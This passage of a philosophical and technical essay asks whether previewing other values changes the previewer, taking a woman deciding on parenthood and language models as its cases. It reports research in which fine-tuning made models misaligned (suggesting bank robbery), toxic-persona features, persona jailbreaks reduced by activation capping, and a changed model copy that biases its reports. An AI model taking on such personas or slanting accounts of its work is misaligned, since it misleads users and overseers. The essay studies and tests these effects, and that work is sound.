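Emergent misalignment first attracted attention when researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or mathematics has the same effect. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly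 wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd advice.

To find the cause, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the thousand that fine-tuning had strengthened most and tested the effect of turning each one up. Ten of them controlled misalignment especially well, and the most effective was one they call the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes named their new character, for instance as a "bad boy" persona.

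If Wang and colleagues are right, emergent misalignment also draws on a character that the network learned from its training text, which makes it harder to separate selecting a character from reshaping an outlook. Both accounts can still be true. Instructing a model to play Darwin changes the character for one conversation and leaves the Assistant as it was, whereas training on bad advice teaches the network that the Assistant talks this way. Training may only have strengthened a character the network already contained, but anyone who then asks the Assistant for help meets a different outlook.

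Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. In one model, turning up a single feature made 62 per cent of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated such features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same material did once a model had rewritten it as questions and answers. A network may learn much more about its own character from replies that an assistant appears to have given than from a story about a villain.

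Costa and Vicente proposed that harmful training can damage a network's ability to keep its characters distinct, as well as select a worse character. They tested this by asking models to answer a 30-question moral survey ten times as each of 100 different people, using a six-point scale. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, so its characters had become cruder. They had also become less consistent. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and question, the highest and lowest of the ten ratings differed by at least four points, which never happened in the original model.

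Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Models trained on secure code also gave more extreme answers in one comparison (48 per cent for GPT-4o). Across four model families, their consistency fell by 60 per cent on average, modestly less than the 75 per cent fall for models trained on insecure code.

Researchers disagree about how robust these findings are. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code, which suggests that the change was shallow. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, as few as 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and a second round of training on risky advice failed to corrupt the model again. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of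 the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round corrupted the model again.

This is weaker evidence against emergent misalignment than the paper's title suggests, because Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect. They cast doubt mainly on how quickly it can be reversed and on some of the internal signs others had linked to it. They also tested only one model. Still, their result and that of Vetter and colleagues both suggest that length and format, as well as the content of the advice, affect what a model learns about its character.

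### When previews become training data

Suppose a developer trains a model on Omar's transcript. The trader's claims may have been shallow when the model made them, but training can turn them into lasting dispositions. How far those dispositions spread seems to depend on what surrounds the claims in the training data.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recount. Training had rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it was playing a "nerdy" persona, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they did not belong. Zhao and colleagues studied such leaks by training two small models to show four behaviours, including mentioning goblins and flattering users, each under 15 different sets of instructions. They measured how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its instructions:

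$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training instructions} - \text{average rate under other instructions}$$

If a model mentions goblins in 90 per cent of its replies as a playful character and in 30 per cent otherwise, the narrowness is 60 points. Before training, the researchers also measured how far each set of instructions moved the model's activations from those of its default persona. The further a persona was from the default, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be. The correlations were 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in the first and a third in the second.

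Zhao and colleagues explain this by proposing that the default persona influences every other character. Training under instructions that barely change the Assistant alters this shared persona, while training under a very different character mostly alters that character. In one of their tests, a model trained without a system prompt to accept harmful requests still accepted 26 per cent of them when instructed to refuse.

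This suggests another explanation for the difference between Darwin and the bad medical advice. The instructions for the Darwin answers named him, whereas the medical advice looked like the Assistant's own. Some of what looks like a deeper change may depend on whose answers the network learned to produce. To separate the two explanations, someone could train one model on bad advice from a named quack and another on the same advice with no name attached.

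If the developer keeps the request that set up the trader in Omar's transcript, the trader is a distinct character, and training will probably make the model better at playing him. If the developer splits the conversation into separate replies and drops the request, the same lines become examples of what the Assistant says about clients and pity.

Filtering out harmful text might not stop a model from taking on a character's outlook, because text that is acceptable in one context can cause misalignment in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on answers that were acceptable in their original context. One set concerned animal breeding, where farmers routinely choose animals by sex. After training on it, the models gave misaligned answers to between 29 and 51 per cent of questions about gender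 equality, compared with at most 3.4 per cent before. Their results on general alignment tests hardly changed. In a similar experiment on privacy, adding thousands of general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding examples from the affected subject did. A character's ruthless line is likewise acceptable in a novel, but training on it might do damage that appears only when someone asks the model for advice about a deal.

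A model trained on text that describes a value without endorsing it may still act on that value if the text attributes it to the Assistant. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* reports training a model on documents which said that Qwen3 believes some false claim, but never said that the claim was true. The trained model acted on the claim when its instructions called it Qwen3, but not otherwise.

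Zhao and colleagues found that after they trained a model under its default persona, behaviours it later learned under other instructions spread more widely. When both rounds of training taught the model to mention goblins, average narrowness fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. A developer who had already trained a model on previews in the Assistant's voice could therefore rely less on a character's name to contain later previews.

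Previewing its own future values is especially risky for a model. Suppose the developer is considering whether the Assistant should care more about profit, and asks it to answer a hundred customers as if it already did. The speaker in these answers is the Assistant itself, rather than a character like the trader, and the text is already in the form of questions and replies. If the answers later enter the training data without the instruction to pretend, the model will learn to care more about profit, or at least to advise as though it did, before the developer has decided whether it should.

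## Is being moved by a preview a discovery or a corruption?

A preview can change someone before she has decided anything without harming her. Suppose Ruth spends every Sunday for three months imagining family life. Then she hears that her firm may offer her two years abroad, and she finds herself hoping it won't. Before those three months, she would have been delighted. She may have discovered that she wants something else more, or the imagining may have weakened an ambition she had good reason to keep. Paul examines the same uncertainty through a disagreement about religion.

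### The believer and the sceptic

A sceptic sees no evidence for God and thinks that faith meets a need for comfort. A believer replies that the sceptic has to open his mind before he can detect the evidence. He could join in worship, read Scripture or have long conversations about God to try to see things as a believer does, but he refuses.

The sceptic's reluctance to take the believer's stance looks closed-minded, and Paul considers what might justify it. He may just not want to be that sort of person, as a fashionable man might not want to start dressing badly, but this is usually a bias and doesn't suit someone who claims to be weighing the evidence. He may think faith takes over the mind like a drug, but Paul finds this too crude because many thoughtful people believe in God. She thinks his fear is subtler. He would accept evidence that convinced him by his present standards, but he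 is afraid that taking the believer's stance would change those standards, and that he would then find "evidence" everywhere.

The believer regards the same change as learning. Paul draws on John Calvin's idea of a *sensus divinitatis*, a capacity to sense the divine, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga has defended. On this view, a person who senses God's majesty comes to believe in God without working through an argument, much as someone who feels drops on his head comes to believe that it is raining. Plantinga compares this knowledge to knowing the taste of honey, which nobody can get from a description. If he is right, a sceptic who avoids the experience for fear of coming to believe is avoiding a way to learn the truth.

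Neither of them can settle the matter by his own reasoning, because the sceptic's reason for not trying assumes that the supposed sense is unreliable, and the believer's reason for trying assumes that it works. Trying would not settle it either. If the sceptic came to believe, the believer would say that his sense had awakened, while his old friends would say that he had lost his judgement. If he felt nothing, his friends would say there was nothing to feel, and the believer could say that something was blocking him.

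The believer has the same reason not to imagine unbelief too sympathetically, since she might lose the capacity she relies on. The argument therefore protects whatever outlook a person starts with. Paul ends a draft of the paper by admitting that she has defended closed-mindedness, and that she finds this result repugnant but has no counter-argument.

### Refusing on the strength of what one knows

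Schwenkler's *Risking Belief* asks when the apparent falsity of a view is a good reason not to engage with it. It seems to be a good reason for a secret agent infiltrating an extremist group, who should allow for the chance that months with its members will soften her opposition. But a religious fundamentalist who avoids biology lessons reasons in much the same way, and most of us think she is wrong to do so.

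No simple policy gives the right answer in both cases. If people always protected their central beliefs, the fundamentalist would never learn any biology, but if they always took the risk, they would ignore how often false ideas seem convincing. Engaging cautiously doesn't solve the problem, because people can't stay on guard all the time, and someone who checks every new claim against the belief at stake will never learn that the belief is wrong. Protecting only the beliefs people can give reasons for doesn't help either. It would protect conspiracy theories, since their believers have plenty of reasons, and leave most people's belief in human dignity unprotected, since they can say little to support it.

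Schwenkler's own answer depends on the difference between knowing something and merely believing it. Suppose a man goes home because he thinks he left the stove on. If he knows that it is on, the fact itself can justify his trip. If he has forgotten that he turned it off, only his belief can explain why he went. Now let $P$ be some claim, and compare two ways of reasoning:

- **From knowledge:** $P$ is true, so I should avoid whatever would make me deny it.
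- **From belief:** I believe $P$, so I should avoid whatever would make me deny it.

The second argument would protect any belief, so it is a bad one. The first can be good, but only for someone who knows that $P$ is true. A researcher who knows that an extremist ideology is false can therefore reasonably limit her exposure to it. A conspiracy theorist who avoids newspapers lacks this justification, even if he happens to be right about something.

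The same distinction applies to the ways people change their minds. Schwenkler thinks we know that careful reasoning about public evidence is a good way to learn the age of the Earth, and that reading myths literally is not. We can use this knowledge to decide what to expose ourselves to. An atheist who doesn't actually know that there is no God has good reason to listen to philosophical arguments for God's existence, because argument is a way of learning. He has no such reason to move in with a manipulative cult, which would control his beliefs whether or not they were true.

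The conspiracy theorist also thinks he knows, so reasoning from belief feels to him like reasoning from knowledge. Schwenkler accepts this and says he set out to explain how a refusal could ever be rational, not to tell people whether their own refusals are. That is a fair limit for a theory, but it means the theory can't settle the disagreement between the sceptic and the believer, since each will claim to be the one who knows.

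Schwenkler's first way of reasoning is also hard for Ruth to use, because he is concerned with commitments about how the world is and sets preferences aside. She would have to know something like "my work matters more than family life". It is doubtful that this is a fact she could know, since it may only describe how she ranks things now. His distinction between learning and control is more useful to her, because she can apply it to any influence on her, including her own imagination.

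Even a person who knows that a view is false may have reason to discuss it with those who hold it. *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind* argues that such discussions can correct harmful false beliefs and add to what a community knows. In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind and Replies*, Fantl treats open-mindedness as a willingness to change one's mind, so it seems possible to engage with a view without being open-minded about it. This could work for an argument, which a person can follow and still reject. It is harder with a first-person simulation, because Ruth will learn little about a parent's outlook if she refuses to let any of it appeal to her.

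### Changing in order to find out

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard (2018) describes people who are trying to change what they value. A student takes a class because she wants to love classical music, though it still bores her and she pinches herself to stay awake at concerts. She has an inkling of what is good about it but can't say exactly, because that is what she hopes to learn. Callard calls such a person an *aspirant*.

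Callard uses aspiration to answer a dilemma that she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from values she already had, she has only worked out the consequences of who she was. If it does not, it seems to have come from outside or by accident, so she did not change herself. Callard replies that the later self sets the standard for the change, not the earlier self, as we usually assume. An aspirant looks up to the person she hopes to become and judges herself as an imperfect version of that person. The later self only supplies the standard for judging whether her efforts went well, so nothing in the future causes her to act.

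This makes Ruth's change look much less suspicious, because warming to family life a little each Sunday may be how she comes to see what is good about it. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, notes that people become parents gradually. They fantasise, watch children and try to learn what parenthood is like, and deciding to go ahead is one part of that process. If Ruth is learning in this way, then Ruth as she was in the spring would be a poor judge of the result, just as the bored student would be a poor judge of a symphony.

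Callard thinks aspirants act on a special kind of reason, which she calls *proleptic*. It has one side that appeals to a student now, such as her teacher's approval, and another that she will fully understand only later. *Proleptic Reasons* argues that more familiar reasons cannot explain why aspirants act, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values one already has.

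Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, is not convinced by Callard's account. He once hated running, but he liked being outdoors and clearing his head. Running became easier, he began to enjoy controlling his fatigue, and eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to continue at every stage, and those reasons gradually changed. He also points out that Callard's aspirants all pursue conventional values and have people to imitate. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that they seem to respect their pursuits without really wanting to engage in them.

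These critics mostly object to Callard's explanation of how aspirants reason. The more serious problem for Ruth is that corruption can have the same structure as aspiration. A young man drawn to a violent movement may also begin with an inkling of something admirable. He may look up to mentors, work hard, feel ashamed of his doubts, and say years later that this was what he had wanted all along. By the standards of his later self, everything went well. Callard describes aspiration as learning, but the young man can learn to see the movement's value only if it has any. She acknowledges that people who resist a new value may be right to think they would be giving up known goods for something that "may or may not be good".

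Katsafanas's simpler account has the same gap. Each step may seem reasonable to the person who takes it, even if the last would have horrified the person who took the first. And Ruth is still trying to find out whether to become an aspirant, so she cannot just let a devoted parent set the standard.

### Knowing in advance that one would be moved

Ruth could also ask what follows from the mere expectation that a preview would move her. Roelofs, in *Actually Imagining and Foreseeing Imagining*, considers someone who benefits from an arrangement that does great harm to another person. He knows that he would want to change it if he imagined it vividly and accurately from her point of view, so he takes care not to. The post sets out three views of his situation:

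- On the *dismissive* view, imagining that he never does gives him no reason to change.
- On the *pre-incorporation* view, he should already want what he knows he would want after imagining it.
- On the *deflationary* view, he should change, but only because he must already have beliefs or desires that support changing. Otherwise he couldn't predict how he would react.

Roelofs leans towards pre-incorporation, which explains why the man seems evasive when he avoids the imagining only because he knows what it would do. If pre-incorporation applied to every preview, though, it would have an odd consequence. The sceptic would come under pressure to believe in God as soon as he became sure that imagining faith would convert him, even if he had not imagined anything.

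Roelofs can avoid this consequence, because the argument covers only accurate imagining, but then the argument can't settle the dispute. The sceptic expects the preview to move him but doubts that it would do so by showing him anything true. Ulysses in the altered story isn't sure how he would respond to the song, but he fears that it would change him in ways he now wants to resist. Each has to decide whether to trust such a reaction before he can treat it as a reason.

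The man in the example has less room for doubt than Ruth does. He already knows the arrangement harms someone and presumably thinks harming people is bad, so the deflationary view seems to explain his case well. Ruth knows much less about how a parent's love would affect her. If she knew enough to predict her reaction accurately, she would hardly need the preview. She can also foresee that several attractive lives would move her if she imagined them well, and she cannot live all of them.

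### Four tests for Ruth's change

Vogt, in *Deliberative Imagination*, uses the term *imagination test* for imagining a possible choice to find out whether one would like it. Ruth has run such a test and now doubts the instrument. She could look for signs of learning by asking herself four questions:

1. Can she name what she learned?
2. Would an equally vivid preview of the opposite values move her as much?
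3. Does the change survive a delay?
4. Would her earlier self accept the change if she knew how it came about?

Ruth used to think her sister cancelled dinners because she had lost interest in her friends. Imagining an evening with a feverish child suggested a better explanation, and her sister confirmed it. Ruth clearly learned something, but it doesn't explain why she no longer wants to go abroad. When a friend presses her, she says she has realised how much a child would matter to her. That could be her most important discovery, or it could just describe how she has changed.

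People can pass this test without having learned anything, since they sometimes sincerely invent reasons for attitudes they acquired in another way. People who have learned something real can also fail it: someone who has just tasted honey may be unable to say what she now knows, and Callard's student can't yet explain what is good about music. Katsafanas would expect less of the student, who can say that music seems valuable to her and point to people she respects who love it. But the young man in the violent movement could say the same about his cause.

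**Previewing the opposite.** Ruth now spends as many Sundays imagining herself at sixty without children, with work she is proud of and friends in several countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first preview moved her 12 points towards having a child and the second moves her 9 points back. Each shift has two parts:

$$\text{shift} = r + v$$

Here $r$ is her response to good things about that life she had not appreciated before, and $v$ is the effect of imagining anything so vividly. If $v$ is the same for both previews, it cancels out when she subtracts one shift from the other. Family life then leads by only 3 points, and much of her original enthusiasm may have come from the vividness alone.

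However, $v$ may differ between the two previews. A sick child is more gripping to imagine than a pleasant dinner in Lisbon, whichever life is better. The values of $r$ are not a fair comparison either, because Ruth already lives without children and so has less to learn from the second preview. A small shift might show only that she already knew most of what she imagined. Even two equal shifts would not prove contamination, because both lives could have real attractions that she had overlooked.

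Ruth stops the exercise for six weeks and still hopes that the firm will choose someone else. Her hope is therefore unlikely to be a passing mood, since most of the shift that Rubin-McGregor and colleagues measured after a single session had faded within two days.

By waiting, Ruth can learn whether her change lasts, but not whether it is an improvement. The change that Paul fears is permanent, so it would pass this test. Ulysses would pass easily, as would anyone who had imagined a role so often that it had become a habit. Real discoveries can also fade. A woman who visits her father in hospital may see clearly that she has neglected him, and be neglecting him again by the summer.

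Paul defines mental corruption as a change that one's earlier self would reject, so one test is to ask the earlier self. Suppose Ruth could send either of two true messages back to herself in the spring. Her earlier self would be alarmed to read, "You pictured a sick child every week until your career lost its appeal", but would probably approve if the message were, "You finally thought hard about what your sister has been telling you".

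A complete message would also have to convey what the preview showed her. The earlier Ruth might need to go through the preview herself to understand that part, and she might then no longer judge as she did in the spring. This is the accuracy dilemma again, but it affects the judge rather than the decision.

The earlier self can also be a poor judge. The fundamentalist would reject what a biology course did to her, and a gullible person might approve of a cult's methods. Ruth can reduce this problem by asking her earlier self about the method without mentioning the result. In the spring she would have trusted a frank talk with her sister and distrusted a longing that came from advertisements with babies in them. But a person's ideas about good methods may be what is wrong with her outlook. Schwenkler concludes that somebody could be so mistaken that she had no rational way out, though he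 had hoped to show the opposite. He thinks such a person might need some other reason to take the risk, such as an invitation from someone she loves.

The tests are more useful if Ruth applies them to each part of the change separately. Her new belief about the cancelled dinners does well, since she can state it, check it and explain how she came by it. Suppose she has also become more certain that she would regret childlessness at seventy. She can state this belief too, and it has survived the delay, but it came only from picturing the regret again and again. In the spring she would not have accepted that as evidence, so she should return to her earlier estimate. If she still hopes that someone else gets the posting after doing so, then what she cares about has changed too, and she cannot use the four tests to determine whether she has come to see the value of family life or stopped seeing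 the value of her work.

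## Can a preview be arranged so that the previewer stays unchanged?

Ruth's four tests came too late to help her much, because she had to interpret the results with a judgement that her Sundays might already have changed. In the spring, she could still have protected herself by relying on other people's experience, limiting in advance what the imagining could lead her to do, or deciding without a preview. With a language model, a developer can also copy the model, let the copy do the previewing and then delete it.

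### Relying on what other people report

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes the missing preview as a gap in the way we decide. Ruth might fill that gap with what other people tell her. In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) mentions Harman as one philosopher who thinks testimony can tell us enough about such experiences.

Suppose Ruth questions ten women who loved their work and travelled often before they had children, and eight of them are glad they became mothers. Ten women like her are better evidence than one sister. But the eight are judging by values that motherhood may have given them, so Ruth can't tell from their answers how their lives would look by her present standards. She could get closer to that by asking for facts, such as how often they travel now and whether they have turned down promotions. She can then apply her own values to the answers, with less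 risk of altering those values than if she imagined being one of the women.

The drawback is that Ruth has to judge from the outside what an evening with a sick child would be worth to her. If Cappelen and Dever are right that we can account for empathy without a first-person point of view, she loses less by this than Paul thinks. She also has to know what to ask, and Arpaly's point about desires suggests that her questions will mostly reflect what matters to a woman without children. Open questions would help, but they invite long, vivid answers that make it hard for her not to imagine herself in the story. If one of the women describes the night her son stopped breathing, for example, Ruth may end up previewing motherhood anyway.

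### Binding oneself beforehand

In the original story, Ulysses hears the song safely because his crew follow the orders he gave before it and ignore the ones he gives during it. Ruth could do something similar in the spring by promising not to answer her firm until six weeks after her last Sunday exercise, and asking Nadia to hold her to it. That would stop her from turning down the posting while she was still alarmed about an imaginary child.

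Binding restricts only what Ruth does, so a temporary binding would not help if the preview had permanently changed how she judges, which is the change she fears. In Paul's version of the story, the crew must eventually untie Ulysses, and he will then act on whatever the song has made him want. Ruth would be in the same position when her six weeks ended. She could bind herself permanently, for instance by signing a contract to go abroad, but then nothing she learned on her Sundays could affect the decision, and she would have no reason to do the exercise.

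She might instead bind herself to a procedure, such as turning down the posting only for a reason that Nadia, who has not done the exercise, also finds convincing. Nadia would probably accept that Ruth had misunderstood why her sister cancelled dinners. She might not be convinced by Ruth's new sense of how much a child would matter, even if it was a real discovery. Nadia's judgement is useful because she has not been through the preview, but for the same reason she may not recognise something that only the preview could show.

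### Deciding from values one already has

According to McQueen, Paul advises people who cannot preview a transformative experience to choose on the basis of "revelation". Ruth cannot know what being a parent would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out who she would become. If she wants to, she can rationally have a child for the sake of that discovery.

McQueen accepts that this is a reason but thinks it should often carry little weight. People also have a *practical identity*, made up of their values, preferences, commitments and social roles, and the parts they endorse give them reasons to act regardless of how the result may feel. *Choosing to be changed* gives the example of Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering in a hospital in war-torn Syria. Julia can't know what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she knows she values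 being a doctor and helping people in need, and this gives her a good reason to go.

One objection is that Julia's values may change in Syria, so she can't use her present values to judge which choice will satisfy her later. McQueen asks why this should matter to her now, if she can't predict or control the change. People who care about integrity want their choices to express what is important to them, whatever they may come to prefer afterwards. This is a good reply for Julia, who isn't asking how the experience would feel, but it is less helpful to Ruth, who is.

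McQueen also has a moral argument against relying on revelation. A woman should be able to justify having a child to that child and to her partner, and "to find out what it was like" is a poor justification. Loving her partner or valuing family life would be a better one. This suggests that Ruth's question is too narrow if she spends her Sundays considering only how parenthood would feel to her.

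On McQueen's account, someone who values regular travel, time alone and dedication to a career has reasons not to become a parent, while someone who values family life and caring for others has reasons to become one. Ruth's present priorities would mostly count against having a child. With this method, she would therefore use her current values to decide whether to acquire new ones, but she hoped a preview would help her question whether to rely on them. The method can still favour change, because her practical identity includes the kind of person she wants to be. If she wishes she cared more for other people, she can count that wish in favour of parenthood without imagining a child.

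If some of her values favor the choice and others oppose it, McQueen would let her break the tie with her curiosity about new experiences or her confidence that she copes well with whatever happens. But the method doesn't test whether the values are good, so the young man in the violent movement could follow it with complete integrity.

### Sending a copy

The developer considering whether the Assistant should care more about profit can have it answer the hundred customers in a separate conversation and keep the answers out of any training data. Nothing from the preview will then reach Omar or other users. If she suspects that instructions produce only a shallow imitation, she can train a copy of the weights on profit-minded answers and keep using the original weights for everyone else. Ruth would need a twin to do the same, one who could raise a child for a few years and then tell her about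 it.

The developer must then decide how much of the preview to show the Assistant. Even a summary, which leaves out most of the conversation, may not be safe. Coding agents summarize long sessions to compress the context, and Ding and colleagues compared the drift just before and just after 169 of these compressions. On their scale from 0 to 3, the average change was −0.03, within the ±0.08 range they had decided beforehand to treat as no change. In the first five compressions of their main session, drift rose about as often as it fell.

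So compressing the context does not reliably undo drift, possibly because a summary still contains material from the session. That drift was mostly in the models' manner, but a summary of the profit preview could also pass on some of its influence. The developer can avoid this by reading the answers herself and never showing them to the Assistant. The Assistant would then stay unchanged, but it would learn nothing about the values she may give it.

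### Comparing answers before and after

Omar can use copies to check whether playing the ruthless trader affects the model's later advice. Suppose he writes a questionnaire of 40 dilemmas about money and honesty, including the one about his neighbour's watch. He scores each set of answers from 0 (always honest) to 100 (always ruthless). He gives the questionnaire to 25 copies of the model in each of three situations. As a control, one group first reads a conversation as long as the trader's, in which the model helped to edit a cookery book. All the numbers in this example are invented:

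| When the copies answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| At the start of a fresh conversation | 20 |
| After fifty turns of editing a cookery book | 24 |
| After fifty turns as the trader and a request to drop the role | 31 |

The score after the trader is 11 points higher than at the start. But the cookery book raised it by 4 points without any ruthless character, so some of the rise probably comes from having a long conversation at all. Subtracting that part leaves

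$$(31 - 20) - (24 - 20) = 7$$

Omar also has to allow for *repeat-test noise*, the variation he would see if he gave the same questionnaire twice in the same situation. Suppose the scores of individual copies have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of 25 copies is more stable, with a standard error of $5/\sqrt{25} = 1$. The starting score of 20 cancels out of the subtraction above, so the result depends on two averages, and its standard error is

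$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4$$

Noise alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3 points, which is twice the standard error. The remaining 7 points are therefore very unlikely to be noise, and the real effect is probably between 4 and 10 points. If Omar had tested only one copy in each situation, the standard error would have been about 7 points, and he could not have distinguished the trader's effect from chance.

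All 25 copies in the last row read the same transcript, so the result applies only to that conversation. Omar would have to repeat the whole role-play several times to find out how ruthless traders affect the model in general.

Noise has misled researchers too. At one point in their main session, Ding and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 each of their five questions once and found a drift gap of −1.00, which meant the model was more cautious after the real session than after filler. When they asked each question 25 times, the gap was +0.44. Missing answers had also distorted the first result.

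Leins and colleagues allowed for noise in their study of simulated students with ADHD. They compared each conversation with its own first score, and some of their methods added a reminder of the role only if the score had moved by about 4.3 points out of 54. They based this threshold on how much first scores varied among conversations without reminders.

Ruth could rate her own priorities in the spring and again in the autumn, but she couldn't tell whether the preview had caused any change, because nobody can compare her with a Ruth who spent the same Sundays gardening.

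### Holding the activations in place

Someone who can run the model directly may also be able to prevent some of the drift. Lu and colleagues developed *activation capping*, which keeps a model from moving too far from its usual character along the Assistant Axis. If $h$ is the model's activations at one layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed, the method replaces $h$ with

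$$h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

For example, if the limit is 10, the formula adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction to a reply at position 7 and leaves a reply at position 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the limit at the 25th percentile of positions in their earlier recordings, which was close to the Assistant's average. They applied it at several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

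They tested capping on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65 and 89 per cent of these prompts, compared with at most 4.5 per cent when given the questions alone. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But a cut of that size would still leave harmful answers to about a quarter or a third of the prompts.

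Capping can also spoil the preview. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. If Omar capped his trader, it might start recommending honesty, and he would learn little about a ruthless outlook. It might be better to cap the model only when he asks for advice, after the role-play, but Lu and colleagues applied the cap throughout each conversation and did not test this.

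The uncapped broker also moved back towards the Assistant after several requests for ordinary explanations. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but then refused one about a fake passport about half the time. Ordinary work may therefore have some of the same effect as capping, though this evidence comes from a single conversation.

The limit may need adjusting for each language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set on English text do not transfer to other languages in Qwen. If the model's normal position in another language is below the English limit, applying that limit will change even its ordinary replies.

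Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the most advanced models and that one direction may not capture everything about the Assistant. When Ding and colleagues used a different method to push Qwen back along the same axis, it did not go back to answering cautiously. So even if capping keeps a model in the Assistant's usual range, Omar still needs the questionnaire to find out whether the model's advice has changed.

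### Reminding the model of its role

Omar probably uses a commercial chatbot, so he can't change its activations, but he can add text to the conversation. Ding and colleagues tested a short exchange that they call an *anchor*. It contains a reminder that begins "You are an AI assistant. You don't have aesthetic preferences" and an example of answering a request with a single bare command. They inserted it once, after the coding session and before their personal questions.

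The anchor raised nearly all the models they tested close to the top of the scale. To find out why, the researchers compared it with other insertions in ten sessions, using Sonnet 5. Higher scores mean that the model was more like the usual Assistant:

| Text inserted before the question | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| A request for short headings, with an example | 1.90 |
| A request for bare unit conversions, with an example | 2.00 |
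| A request for short numbered lists, with an example | 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

Even a request for unit conversions raised the score, so part of the effect comes from any short, orderly exchange. The anchor added another 0.9 points, but this doesn't show that it restored the model's usual character. The anchor described the model as having no aesthetic preferences, and one of the five questions was about what kind of code the model found most beautiful, so the model could get a high score by repeating the anchor.

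Ding and colleagues also tested the anchor on four strict output formats that it did not mention. Sonnet 5 followed them 82 per cent of the time after the session alone, 90 per cent with the anchor and 89 per cent with the unit conversions. The statement about being an AI assistant seems to have added almost nothing on this test beyond the effect of the unit conversions.

The anchor's effect lasted even when the researchers inserted up to 20 routine exchanges between the anchor and the questions, with Sonnet 4.5 still getting the highest score on all five. Repeating the original goal of a coding session worked less well, and its effect faded.

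Leins and colleagues tested reminders meant to preserve an assigned role, and their results suggest that specific reminders work better than general ones. Telling the model to remember its persona slowed the decline in ADHD symptoms by 22 to 27 per cent, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35 to 38 per cent. Instructions about the particular symptoms that had faded or become too strong slowed it by 87 per cent.

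Omar might therefore get better advice by reminding the model to be fair to people who don't know what their property is worth. That is sensible if he only wants good advice about the watch. But he can't then use the watch to test whether the trader left a trace, because the reminder practically gives the model the answer.

### What these arrangements can miss

A report from a copy can bring back the problem that the copy was meant to avoid. Suppose the developer tells the Assistant only that the profit-minded copy recommended the more expensive product to 70 of 100 customers. The Assistant is unlikely to change much, but it also learns little about why the copy made those choices or what it came to notice. If the copy explains its outlook fully and persuasively, the Assistant will read much of what made the preview risky. This is a weaker form of the accuracy dilemma, because the report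 is shorter than the preview, it can be clearly labelled as describing a trial, and the developer can remove it afterwards. But some models drifted within the first few steps of a coding session, so a short report is not necessarily harmless.

A copy that has really changed may also argue for its new values, even without trying to deceive anyone. It may count the customers who spent more as successes and choose its examples accordingly. Ruth's sister might do the same when she describes parenthood. The developer could make such biased selection harder by writing the questions before the preview and asking only what each customer needed, what the copy recommended and what it cost. She could also run a second copy with the opposite values and compare the two reports.

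But fixed questions can miss a discovery. Perhaps the profit-minded copy noticed that the Assistant's usual advice leads small shops to charge too little to survive. If the form covers only the customers' costs, the developer will never hear about this.

Questionnaires, too, can miss changes in topics they don't cover. In Bakman and colleagues' animal-breeding experiment, models gave much worse answers about gender equality while their results on general alignment tests hardly changed. If Omar's 40 dilemmas are all about buying and selling, the model could score 20 again even if it had become harsher about when a landlord should evict a tenant. A questionnaire can also be too easy. When Ding and colleagues first tested the anchor on other formats, they used instructions so emphatic that all 900 answers passed, with or without the anchor, so the test could not have detected an improvement.
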